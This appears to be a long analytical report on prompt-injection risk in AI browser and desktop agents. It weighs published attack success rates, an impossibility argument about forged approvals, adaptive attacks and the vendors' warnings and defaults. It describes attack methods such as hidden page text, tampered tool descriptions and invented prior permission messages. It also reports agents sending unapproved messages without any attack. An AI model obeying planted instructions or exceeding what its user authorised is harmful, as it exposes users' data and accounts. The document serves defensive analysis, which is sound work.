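Developers know their own safeguards and choose their own test cases, so outside attackers provide a useful check. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan and sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Some of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in simulated tasks. In eight of the 41 scenarios, the agent worked through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

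In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails, and the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary. The user could then miss the deadline without learning why.

Participants made about 272,000 attack attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the scenarios where agents operated a screen, the rate was 3.1% overall, 1.1% for Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A warning that applies equally well to every browser agent therefore omits information users could act on, because the risk can be several times higher with one product than with another.

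Opus 4.5 looks less secure when the results are counted by scenario. Participants successfully attacked it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks also continued at a roughly constant pace, so attackers were not running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to a single attack, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know much less. But the average also includes hundreds of thousands of exploratory attempts by people of very different skill. When the researchers reran attacks that had already worked, the attacks succeeded again at least half the time against models in the Claude and GPT families. A criminal with a proven attack can send the same text to thousands of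 people, and until the developer fixes the weakness, the chance that it works on each person's agent could be much closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

Attacks that work on one product can also work on others. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Switching to another agent after a publicised attack might therefore not help.

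The competition tested models from 2025 in simulated settings, without all the protections of a finished browser. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested the products themselves. In January and February 2026, they used specially built websites to examine Brave Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI mode and Perplexity's Comet. They tested what each agent could read and do when a page contained material from another site, which the same-origin policy normally keeps separate. They did not measure success rates.

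Researchers testing seven browsers made one site steal content from another site embedded in the same page in Atlas's agent mode. They also made the embedded site steal from the page around it, as a malicious advertisement might. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the access this theft requires. The researchers' injections failed on those three, but they tried only simple ones. The remaining browsers gave their agents less access. Firefox, for example, sent the model only the text of the main page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. This made it the safest of the seven but also one of the least capable.

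The companies had more than 60 days' notice of the findings. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The University of Washington later reported that Perplexity had also declined it, and that Anthropic and Firefox had not responded.

OpenAI's objection has some merit, because in the researchers' basic test of whether an agent obeys a page, the user asked the agent to follow the page's instructions, which a real victim would be unlikely to do. But the findings about access matter even if injections are rare, because they show how much damage an injection could do. In four of the seven browsers, the barrier between sites depended entirely on the agent resisting planted text.

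Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that users avoid agentic browsers for now, a stronger warning than any of the developers gave. On the project's website, they gave the milder advice to be cautious, particularly with Claude for Chrome because it can run its own code inside web pages. Microsoft partly funded the research with gifts, and its browser was among the more restrictive ones. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, and the other products may also have changed.

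### What happens over many attacks

Even when a single attack is unlikely to succeed, repeated attacks can make at least one success likely. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, with *p* = 11.2% and ten attacks, the chance that all ten fail is 0.888^10, or about 30%, so the chance of at least one success is about 70%.

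| Success rate per attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 70% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |

If 0.08% of attacks succeed, a user whose agent meets a hundred attacks will probably be fine, but one whose agent meets a thousand is more likely than not to suffer at least one successful attack. The published rate could therefore mislead the second user about their risk.

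Real attacks are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from another Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. Attackers with ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, close to the 38% that the formula predicts. With 100 attempts they reached 63%, well below the predicted 99%. The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. A few attempts will find a weakness if the agent has one that the attacker can exploit, so most of the later attempts are spent on tasks where they achieve little.

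The formula therefore tends to overstate the chance that at least one attack in a long series succeeds. But it does not overstate the total harm, because the average number of successes is *n* × *p* whether or not the attacks are independent. At a rate of 0.08%, a thousand attacks produce 0.8 successes on average. If the attacks are related, those successes are concentrated among fewer users, such as those whose tasks expose a particular weakness.

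### Why a user cannot work out a personal risk

To estimate their expected loss, users would have to multiply the number of attacks the agent will encounter by the chance that each succeeds and by the average loss from a successful attack. Developers publish estimates only of the chance of success.

Two hypothetical users have the same agent, and attacks on it have a true success rate of 0.08%. The first uses it to compare prices without logging in, meets ten attacks a year and would lose about $50 if one succeeded, so the expected loss is 40 cents a year. The second lets it handle a business mailbox, meets a thousand attacks a year and would lose about $5,000 each time one succeeded, so the expected loss is $4,000 a year. The second user's expected loss is ten thousand times as large, although the published attack success rate is the same for both.

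Users can roughly guess how much damage a successful attack could do, since they know what is in their accounts, but they have almost no way to estimate how many attacks their agent will meet. The best evidence for the public web comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. After removing harmless matches, such as news articles about the subject, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that opened 100 random pages a day would meet one of them about every three and a half years.

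Site operators had planted about 81% of the injections in the archive. Many wanted to stop AI programs from copying personal or copyrighted material, to expose automated visitors, or to make a program produce nonsense. Other injections were meant to get good reviews or promote a product. Most were not attempts at theft. Across the archive and two further sources, the researchers found more than 15,000 injections, of which only 13 were meant to extract confidential information. Nine of those were aimed at the AI system's own hidden instructions.

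The researchers tested instructions planted in web pages by having 13 models summarise the pages across 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the planted instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The trials covered only summarising, and an agent with access to accounts could do more harm by following such instructions.

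The search probably missed many attacks because it could find only injections that used familiar phrases, which a forged approval from a manager might not contain. Common Crawl also covers only public pages, not the private mailboxes, shared documents and calendars where an attacker could reach a chosen victim, as in the tax-documents case. The confirmed pages belonged to only 285 sites, so an agent's exposure depends heavily on which sites it visits. The findings of Khodayari and colleagues therefore offer some reassurance to users who send an agent to ordinary public sites, but very little to those who give it access to their inbox.

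### Whether prompt injection can ever be solved

More testing might narrow these estimates, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some risk will remain however good the agent becomes. They draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether it is proper to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what conditions it may be shared. For example, it may be proper to send tax documents to an accountant with the client's consent, but not to a stranger. An attacker can therefore succeed without an obvious command by deceiving the agent about one of these facts.

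Their proof compares a real approval with a forged one that looks the same to the agent, even after it has checked everything it can. Whatever rule the agent follows, it must act with the same probability, *q*, in both cases. It therefore obeys the forged approval with probability *q* and wrongly rejects the real one with probability 1 − *q*. These error probabilities always add up to one, so training the agent to be more cautious makes it obey fewer forged approvals but reject more real ones.

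The proof applies only when the agent cannot tell the two situations apart, and it does not establish that such cases will always exist. An agent could verify the sender's identity cryptographically, consult a reliable record or ask the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new ones. That prediction is plausible, but it is not part of the proof. The proof also does not show how common these cases are. If an agent met one in every million tasks, prompt injection would matter very little in practice, even though it would remain unsolved in theory.

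Their main experiment suggests that such cases could be easy to create. They gave an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 requests that did not authorise it to send anything. Test emails that had not been refined made it send a message in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had the same model play the attacker and rewrite the emails in response to each failure, with up to 15 tries in each of three runs. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by inventing an earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. The resulting emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

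Filters may also miss emails that falsely claim authority. In a separate test, two Meta filters had to distinguish these emails from similar ones that did not make such claims. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.43 and 0.59.

The 96.7% rate does not measure the risk of using a commercial product, because the attacker could read the assistant's instructions and had up to 45 chances, and the assistant did not have to ask a user before sending. Even so, the first rewritten email worked 61.4% of the time.

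### Whether developers can keep reducing the risk

OpenAI accepts that prompt injection may never be fully solved, but it expects its work to reduce the real-world risk "materially" over time. These positions are compatible because an agent might always be vulnerable to a few attacks that look exactly like legitimate content, even as its developer eliminates thousands of cruder ones.

OpenAI bases its optimism on the automated attacker it used to test Atlas. The attacker tries an attack on a simulated copy of the agent, studies the agent's reasoning, and improves the attack before trying again. Outsiders cannot see that reasoning, so OpenAI has an advantage in finding weaknesses first. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. This is good evidence that OpenAI can find some attacks before criminals do. But without attack success rates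 from before and after the resulting update, it does not show how much safer Atlas became.

Anthropic's repeated tests are better evidence, because they show lower attack success rates for newer models and safeguards under the same conditions. But attackers can change their methods too. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, the success rate against the same model on the same task rose from under 1% to almost 97% when the attacker began to adapt. A developer could therefore truthfully report a low rate even if its users face adaptive attackers who succeed far more often.

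Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect attackers to rely more on false context as models learn to ignore crude commands. Of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found on live websites, 99% directly told the model to abandon its task. But they had searched for phrases of exactly that kind, so their results can't show whether subtler attacks were already common.

Anthropic's own testing shows that progress can be uneven. In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model on the external injection test but accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The second finding concerns the weakness that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian exploited, although it comes from a general test of the model's behaviour, and the claims may have come from the model's supposed user rather than from a web page.

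Attack success rates can therefore fall steadily, and Anthropic has shown some reduction, but developers can demonstrate a steady decline only by testing each new version against attackers who adapt. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios and current models, because fixed tests quickly go out of date. If the rates kept falling under those conditions, developers would have a much stronger case.

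### Which warnings the evidence supports

Outside testers have repeatedly found attacks that work, so OpenAI was right to tell Atlas users that its safeguards would not stop every attack, and Anthropic is right that the risk is not zero. The stronger warning that the problem may never be solved is well supported for agents with wide discretion to act on strangers' messages, but it is too broad for agents that can only summarise those messages.

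The impossibility argument most strongly supports the advice to limit access. An agent that cannot send email has a *q* of zero for every request to send one, real or forged.

There is also some reason for agents to ask users for confirmation, because users often know things the agent doesn't, such as whether they have hired a new accountant. But users may know no more than the agent when an email claims that the head of their department has approved a refund.

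The evidence on narrow instructions is mixed. In a separate test with no attacker, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used an email thread that combined a task the user had authorised with a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that any outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. OpenAI's advice to request specific tasks could be more useful if it also told users to state what the agent must not do. That would help most when the agent oversteps without being attacked, since an attacker can still forge the user's approval.

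Anthropic's "less than 0.08%" figure is the least useful part of its warning, even if it is accurate. It might persuade a user that the extension is safe enough for a mailbox, but it comes from tests of known techniques and doesn't measure how many attacks that mailbox will receive. It would be more useful to give attack success rates for the choices users face, such as approving every action or letting Claude approve most of them, with each choice tested against the same adaptive attacker.

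## Preview labels, risk labels and default settings

Many people who use a browser agent will never open its help article, but most will have seen any label the developer put on it, and all of them start with its default settings. A label such as "research preview" is in effect a very short warning, and the default settings determine how much the agent may do unless the user changes them. Comparing successive versions of a product can show whether the developer dropped a label because the risk had fallen, and whether the settings match the developer's advice.

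### What "research preview" and "beta" tell users

When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, it called the product a research preview, meaning that it "has limitations and will evolve based on user feedback". Anthropic piloted its Chrome extension with trusted users in August 2025 to learn which protections worked. It said its own tests could not reproduce the variety of sites people visit and requests they make. From these statements, users can expect faults, frequent changes and a developer that learns from what goes wrong, but they can't tell how serious the faults might be or what result would end the preview.

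"Beta" usually describes a wider release of an unfinished product, but Anthropic does not apply "research preview" and "beta" in a fixed order. Its Chrome extension went from research preview to beta to general availability. Cowork skipped the beta stage, while computer use for programmers began as a beta in 2024. Anthropic's *Release notes* list Claude Duet, an agent that acts proactively, as a research preview in October 2026. Two weeks later they list a feature that links users' bank and investment accounts to Claude as a beta. The labels alone do not show which of these products Anthropic had tested more thoroughly.

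### Claude in Chrome: from 1,000 testers to every paid plan

Anthropic chose its first testers from subscribers to Max, a plan that cost $100 or $200 a month when Willison wrote about it in January 2026. It asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting in their browser and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. This selection was a safeguard, since an attack on such a tester would probably do less damage.

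The safeguard weakened as more people gained access. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* list access for 10,000 users on 16 September 2025, everyone left on the waitlist on 29 September, all Max subscribers on 24 November and every paid plan on 18 December. Over the same months, Anthropic made the extension easier to leave unattended. In September it let tasks continue after the user switched tabs, and added notifications so that people could do other work until Claude needed them. In November it added scheduled tasks and let users approve a plan once and have Claude carry it all out without asking again.

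Anthropic had said it wanted to bring attack success rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but did not name a figure. In November, it cited improved test results, including the 1.4% rate for Opus 4.5, as a reason for moving from research preview to beta. In December, it opened the beta to the $20-a-month Pro plan, and its notes for that change include no new result.

The beta ended on 26 August 2026, exactly a year after the pilot began. Anthropic reported in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that no attack in its original test now succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without additional safeguards, so it had retired that test. In a harder test, built from attacks by professional testers and run with all the safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic judged low-severity.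 By any reasonable reading, these results met Anthropic's condition.

The harder test also showed the limits of the earlier evidence. Anthropic ran it on Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, and 16.7% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded. That is about twelve times the rate it had published for the same model when the beta began. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and criminals may not have had such strong attacks in 2025. Still, the people who joined the beta that winter had a product that a skilled attacker could fool much more often than the published rate suggested. A future test could likewise find higher success rates than the zeros of August 2026, and Anthropic allows for this by calling prompt injection "a moving target".

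The new label did not appear on every page. In November 2026, Anthropic's safety article still described the extension as "in beta in the Chrome browser". An edition of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* labeled the extension generally available when used through Cowork or Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent), but beta when used in Chrome itself.

When the extension moved from beta to general availability, Anthropic kept its advice to avoid financial, legal and medical matters, and work accounts with sensitive company data. Yet it promoted the general release as a way to reach "internal dashboards, legacy systems, and vendor portals" with the user's existing logins. Internal dashboards are likely to contain sensitive company data, so an employee who had read only the announcement would have good reason to think that Anthropic recommended a use it strongly advises against.

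When the pilot began, Willison credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to security risks, but he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to prove "fatally flawed". The 2026 results count against that prediction for known attacks. The advice still in place supports a weaker version of it, because after a year of work Anthropic still would not recommend the extension for some of the most valuable things people do in a browser.

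### Cowork and OpenAI's previews

Anthropic expanded access to Cowork much faster. It released the product on 12 January 2026 to Max subscribers with Macs, added Pro subscribers four days later, and reached Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January. In *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic said it was releasing the product early to learn what people used it for and how they thought it could be better. It set no condition for ending the preview. It recommended precautions, but also encouraged users to "try things you don't expect to work: you might be surprised!" That invitation carries some risk, since Anthropic warned in the same post that Cowork could delete users' files.

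The preview lasted less than three months. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, which announced general availability on 9 April, describes how widely companies had adopted the product and introduces spending limits, usage reports and controls over which employees may use it. It contains no attack-test results and does not mention prompt injection. The new controls improve security somewhat, since an administrator can now let a connector read but not write. However, a Pro subscriber working alone has no administrator, and the announcement gave that person no reason to think Cowork was safer than in January.

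Cowork's general availability label did not apply to some of its riskiest parts. Cowork ran in an isolated virtual machine and could open only the folders a user had chosen, which Anthropic could argue justified a shorter trial. But it could also work through Claude in Chrome, which was still in beta in April, and Anthropic had added computer use to it as a research preview only seventeen days before general availability. In its October safety article, Anthropic warns that nothing isolates computer use from what is on the screen.

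OpenAI planned to extend access to Operator and build it into ChatGPT once the company was "confident in its safety and usability at scale". Less than six months later, it built Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent, which Altman still called experimental. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had met its condition, because it had not said what evidence would justify that confidence.

In Atlas, OpenAI applied the "preview" label only to agent mode. Anyone with a Mac could use the browser, including people on the free plan, but only Plus, Pro and Business users could use agent mode. According to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025), agent mode also displayed a warning that attackers might break OpenAI's safeguards, gain access to the user's data or act as the user on logged-in sites. This warning was more informative than "preview", and users saw it when they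 were about to take the risk.

OpenAI then discontinued the browser less than nine months after launch, so users who were waiting for agent mode to leave preview before trusting it never saw that happen. PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* (2026) describes the browser's replacement as an agent that can work on one project for hours without continuous supervision.

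| Product | First users | Reason given for wider release | Warnings that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | 1,000 paying Max subscribers | Attack tests in November 2025 and August 2026 | Avoid financial, legal, medical and sensitive work tasks |
| Cowork | Paying Max subscribers with Macs | Adoption by companies; new administrator controls | Keep sensitive files away; watch for suspicious actions |
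| Operator | Paying Pro subscribers in the United States | Confidence in safety and usability at scale | Limit ChatGPT agent's access; approve consequential actions |
| Atlas agent mode | Paying Plus, Pro and Business users | None; OpenAI discontinued the browser | Safeguards in the later cloud browser "do not eliminate every risk" |

Every user in the second column was paying. Charging keeps the initial group of users small, and people who pay for an expensive plan may be more experienced than average. But a customer who pays $100 a month may also assume the product is finished, despite its label.

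### "Elevated Risk" labels

A preview label describes how finished a product is, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. OpenAI introduced a label for danger on 13 February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The "Elevated Risk" label applies to a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex, the company's coding assistant. OpenAI believes the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the risks of how these features use a network.

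OpenAI's main example is internet access for Codex, which a programmer might turn on to let it look up documentation. The settings screen shows the label beside the switch, with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when access is appropriate. The programmer can restrict Codex to chosen websites on the same screen. Wogalter and colleagues found that warnings work best close to the hazard, and this one appears where the user makes the decision. Other features may come with less guidance, since OpenAI says on its help page only that users will "typically" find it, often behind a link.

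The label has a removal rule, which "research preview" never had. OpenAI says it will remove the label from a feature once it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". Removal therefore depends on risk rather than on the number of customers or the age of the product. However, OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient, and it has not published a threshold or agreed to an outside check. The rule is also looser on OpenAI's help page, *Elevated Risk labels*, which states that the company "may" remove a label once the risks are reasonably mitigated.

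According to the help page, OpenAI offers features marked with the shield and exclamation mark as early access, outside the standard warranties for its generally available services. Few people would guess from the icon, which also warns of danger, that the standard warranties don't apply.

OpenAI defends leaving these features available by arguing that users should decide for themselves, since connecting ChatGPT to apps and the web makes it more useful and some people may be comfortable with the added risk. The argument is persuasive when someone uses an agent to compare prices without logging in, because that person knows roughly what is at stake, would bear any loss and could do the task another way.

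The argument is weaker for a mailbox, because it contains messages from people who have not accepted any risk. The owner can't weigh the risk accurately either. A label saying that the risk is elevated doesn't help much, since the same label covers a feature that might fail once in ten attacks and one that might fail once in ten thousand.

Even when the argument succeeds, it shows only that users should have a choice, not what the default should be. A developer could respect users' freedom just as well by starting with the safer setting and letting them change it.

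### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode in the same post. It disables features by a fixed rule in the software, so it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. Agent mode and deep research stop working, ChatGPT cannot download files, and web browsing uses only saved copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode is meant to block the last step of a data theft, when the agent sends the data to the attacker.

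Planted text can still reach the model with Lockdown Mode on. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* explains that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer, and that data might still escape through an app the user has enabled. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* calls the setting a band-aid for these reasons. That description is accurate because the weakness in the model remains, but it understates the value of the setting, which imposes the kind of limits David C recommended for a system that attackers can always confuse.

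The Decoder reports that on personal accounts, Lockdown Mode lets ChatGPT read data it has already synced from a connected app but blocks live access and any action that writes to the app. In the tax-documents case, a user whose mail was already synced could therefore still get a summary, which the planted email might distort, but ChatGPT could not forward the documents.

OpenAI first offered the setting to large organisations, schools and healthcare providers. OpenAI wrote that it was for a small set of highly security-conscious people, such as executives, and was "not necessary for most users". On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts. According to The Decoder, the help page at that time described prompt injection as "not currently a major risk" but added that the impact could grow. By December OpenAI had dropped that assurance and called prompt injection "a known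 security risk".

The assurance had some basis. Khodayari and colleagues found very few attempts at theft on public web pages, and many people use ChatGPT without connecting it to anything valuable. But a user's need for protection depends more on what they connect than on whether they are an executive. A freelancer who gives an agent access to clients' invoices has more to lose from an attack than an executive who uses one to plan a holiday.

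For people who want a browser agent, the main drawback of Lockdown Mode is that it turns the agent off, which avoids the risk of agent mode without making it safer to use. Administrators of managed workspaces can choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available to employees in Lockdown Mode. Individuals have much less control. They can turn the mode off for one chat, but they will be most tempted to do so when they want ChatGPT to act on their accounts. The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex, so it doesn't cover all of OpenAI's agents.

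### Where the defaults differ from the advice

| Advice | What happens unless the user changes something |
|---|---|
| Review Claude's proposed actions before approving them (Claude in Chrome) | The side panel starts in automatic approval, with a safety check on each action |
| Do not manage financial accounts (Claude in Chrome) | Claude can open financial sites after asking; in August 2025 the extension blocked them |
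| Use a separate browser profile without sensitive accounts (Claude in Chrome) | The extension uses the logins already in the user's browser |
| Block banking and healthcare apps (computer use in Cowork) | Claude asks before using each app; the user has to block the sensitive ones |
| Use logged-out mode when a task needs no login (Atlas, 2025) | The user had to select logged-out mode |
| Turn on features labelled "Elevated Risk" only if comfortable with the risk (OpenAI) | The features are optional |
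| Consider Lockdown Mode when handling sensitive data (ChatGPT) | Off, unless the user or an administrator turns it on |

The most important of these changes is the move to automatic approval. In the 2025 pilot, Claude requested approval before high-risk actions such as publishing or buying, and users had to opt in to the autonomous mode. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the side panel now starts in "Automatically approve", and people who want to review actions must switch to "Manually approve". Their choice carries over to later sessions.

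Automatic approval has a protection that the early autonomous mode lacked. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a separate check that compares a consequential action, such as sending a message, with the user's original request and blocks the action if it does not match. In the tax-documents case, forwarding a file does not match a request for a summary, so the check should stop it. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking the user about each step.

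Anthropic justifies the default by saying that it reduces interruptions "while maintaining oversight". Another argument for it is that people asked to approve every step may stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue, whereas software checks every action equally closely. The August 2026 results support the default, because attacks very rarely succeeded in tests with the automatic check running. The results do not compare this check with people approving actions by hand, so it remains unknown which method stops more attacks.

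A critic would point out that Anthropic's advice to review proposed actions assumes manual approval, whereas by default Claude approves actions itself. Anthropic tells users to switch to manual approval for sensitive files, unfamiliar sites and anything hard to undo. But users then have to recognise before a task begins that it could go wrong, and most people would not think of summarising their email as dangerous. The default may well be better for ordinary browsing, but the software could suggest manual approval when a task involves a mailbox.

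Manual approval also involves less reviewing than its name suggests. In its permissions guide, Anthropic first describes it as a pause before each action, but later explains that Claude proposes a plan with a list of websites and, once the user approves it, acts independently within that plan. Claude still asks before certain steps, such as downloading a file. This is a sensible compromise, but users who chose the mode to see every action would be surprised.

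In a third mode, "Skip all approvals", Claude works without pausing and without automatic checks on its actions. Anthropic recommends it only to users who completely trust everything involved in the task. However, the automatic check uses up part of a subscriber's usage allowance, so skipping it lets people do more work for the same money. Putting a warning in a setting's name may not deter users either. Willison, who had just criticised Cowork's warnings, admitted that he habitually ran Claude Code with a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

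Anthropic also relaxed its restriction on financial sites. It blocked them in the pilot, but Claude now asks for permission before opening one. Anthropic probably made the change because a complete block also prevents harmless tasks such as reading a statement, while a permission request interrupts the user at a relevant moment. Claude is still prohibited from trading. Anthropic kept its advice against managing financial accounts when it removed the block, so the user now makes a decision that the software used to make. The permission request doesn't show whether an attack is under way, and a person who has just asked for help with a bank statement will naturally approve it.

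Users may also struggle to learn which restrictions remain. The permissions guide lists purchases among the actions Claude can never take. Anthropic wrote in its August announcement about the side panel that Claude asks before making a purchase. Under the safety article, users are responsible for any purchases Claude makes. A careful reader of all three could not be sure whether Claude can buy anything.

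The case for using existing logins is that many of the tasks people want done require an account. An agent that started logged out would have to stop and ask, and some users would give up. As a compromise, OpenAI let Atlas users control the agent's logins site by site, Axios reported. Careful users could limit the damage this way, but the option did not protect anyone who left the setting alone.

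### Which warnings became built-in controls

Developers have built some of their advice into software, most clearly for passwords. Operator had users type their own passwords and took no screenshots while they did. Claude in Chrome can now work with the password manager 1Password, which fills in the login directly, so passwords and one-time codes never reach Claude. If an agent never receives a password, an attacker cannot trick it into revealing one. But the agent can still act in the account after login, so this control would not have protected the tax documents.

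Anthropic could previously only recommend that users set up a separate browser profile, but Cowork now provides a similar separation by default. The browser added to Cowork in August 2026 has no automatic access to the user's own tabs, saved passwords or signed-in sessions, as eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* (2026) reports. Importing logins removes much of this separation.

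Cowork's handling of file deletion changed in a similar way. At launch, Anthropic advised users to give Claude very clear instructions about deleting files. Cowork later began to always ask before permanently deleting files, which protects even users who have never heard of the danger.

These controls deal with things that software can identify exactly, such as a password field or a command to delete. The remaining advice mostly requires judgement from users, who still have to decide which sites to trust, notice when the agent behaves oddly, and keep private information off the screen while it works.

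On 31 October 2026, Anthropic warned users of its Chrome extension that Claude "can't filter sensitive content out of what it sees", and gave this as the reason to avoid sensitive sites. By 21 November, it had removed that explanation without a visible replacement but still advised users to avoid those sites. Anthropic may have added a filter, but the later edition does not mention one. It does disclose that the automatic check can see the latest screenshot and that Anthropic can keep a copy.

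## Experiments on whether users notice trouble

Developers still rely on users to notice when an agent behaves oddly or asks to do something it shouldn't. Researchers can test whether users do by giving them an agent that misbehaves and recording who catches it. In several such experiments, participants missed most of the problems, but their success varied with the kind of warning they saw and how easily they could check the agent's work.

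### Lessons from browser warnings

*You've Been Warned*, a 2008 laboratory study by Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong, tested warnings in ordinary web browsers. The researchers sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people, and 97% fell for at least one. When a browser warning interrupted people and forced them to make a choice, 79% heeded it, but only one participant heeded a passive warning.

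In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings shown on people's own computers. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. Most people therefore heed a good interruptive warning when their own data is at stake. But Chrome users continued past 70% of the warnings about a site's encrypted connection, compared with a third for Firefox users. Akhawe and Felt concluded that a warning's design can make a large difference.

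Felt and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's warning about encrypted connections (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). They failed to get people to understand the danger, but nearly 30% more users chose the safe option, which the new design made more prominent. A warning can therefore protect people who don't understand it, if the safe choice is obvious.

The safe choice is often less obvious with an agent's confirmation request than with a browser's phishing warning. A phishing warning concerns a page that there is specific reason to distrust, and the user usually loses little by leaving it. A confirmation request typically concerns an ordinary action, such as sending an email the user asked for, and refusing it can mean abandoning the task. Approval fatigue adds to the difficulty. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that too many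 approval requests can make an agent less safe, partly because an attacker could flood the reviewer with them.

### The "Are You Sure?" experiment

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people recruited online. Most were regular users of AI, and 39% worked in technical jobs. Each person completed three of nine tasks with an agent's help, and every task contained an attack. The agents were real and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they worked with made-up emails, documents and code.

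In the email task, which resembled the tax-documents case, a planted message told the agent to collect personal information from other emails, send it to the attacker, and then delete both the message and the reply. In a travel task, someone tampered with the description of a ride-booking tool so that the agent added $10 to a competitor's fare. A medical task used hidden text to make the agent report a dangerously high depression score. The attack in a cover-letter task was almost harmless, since it only made the agent write "Universität" instead of "University".

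Li and colleagues compared three warnings, showing each participant only one. A static disclaimer appeared once, at the start. A persistent reminder, a small icon with a short text, accompanied every reply from the agent. An interruptive alert appeared when the agent produced suspicious output, and the participant had to acknowledge it before continuing. The researchers later asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, counted both "yes" and "unsure" answers, and asked them to describe what they had noticed.

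Participants sensed something wrong in 8.6% of cases with the static disclaimer, 20.0% with the persistent reminder and 25.0% with the alert. They correctly identified the attack in 2.7% of cases with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. Only 24% of the people who received the disclaimer noticed it, so for most of them it failed at the earliest step in Cranor's account, before understanding or memory.

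Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but their tables imply that it is a share of tasks. Each person did three tasks, and the figures fit participants noticing the attack in 47 of 549 tasks with the disclaimer, 36 of 180 with the reminder and 45 of 180 with the alert. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed at least one attack. That is higher than 8.6%, but someone who notices one attack in three can still lose their data to the other two.

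Participants were also poor judges of their own ability. Three-quarters felt very or extremely confident that they could spot problems in an AI system's output, yet the more confident participants noticed 8.0% of the attacks, compared with 8.9% for the less confident.

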